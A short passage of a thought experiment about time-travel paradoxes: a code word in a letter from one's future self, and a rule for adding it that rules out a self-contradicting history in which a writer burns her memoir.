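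Another danger on a fixed timeline is that you will copy the code word along with the rest of the letter. The word would then give you no more reason to obey than the order alone. To prevent this, you could resolve to add the word only if you have since learned something that would have justified the order even without a letter. Suppose the writer follows this rule. If she burned her memoir because of a letter with the code word and never found out whether the police were coming, she would have to leave the word out of the letter she sends. But the letter she sends is the one she received, which contains the word, so this history contradicts itself and can't happen.
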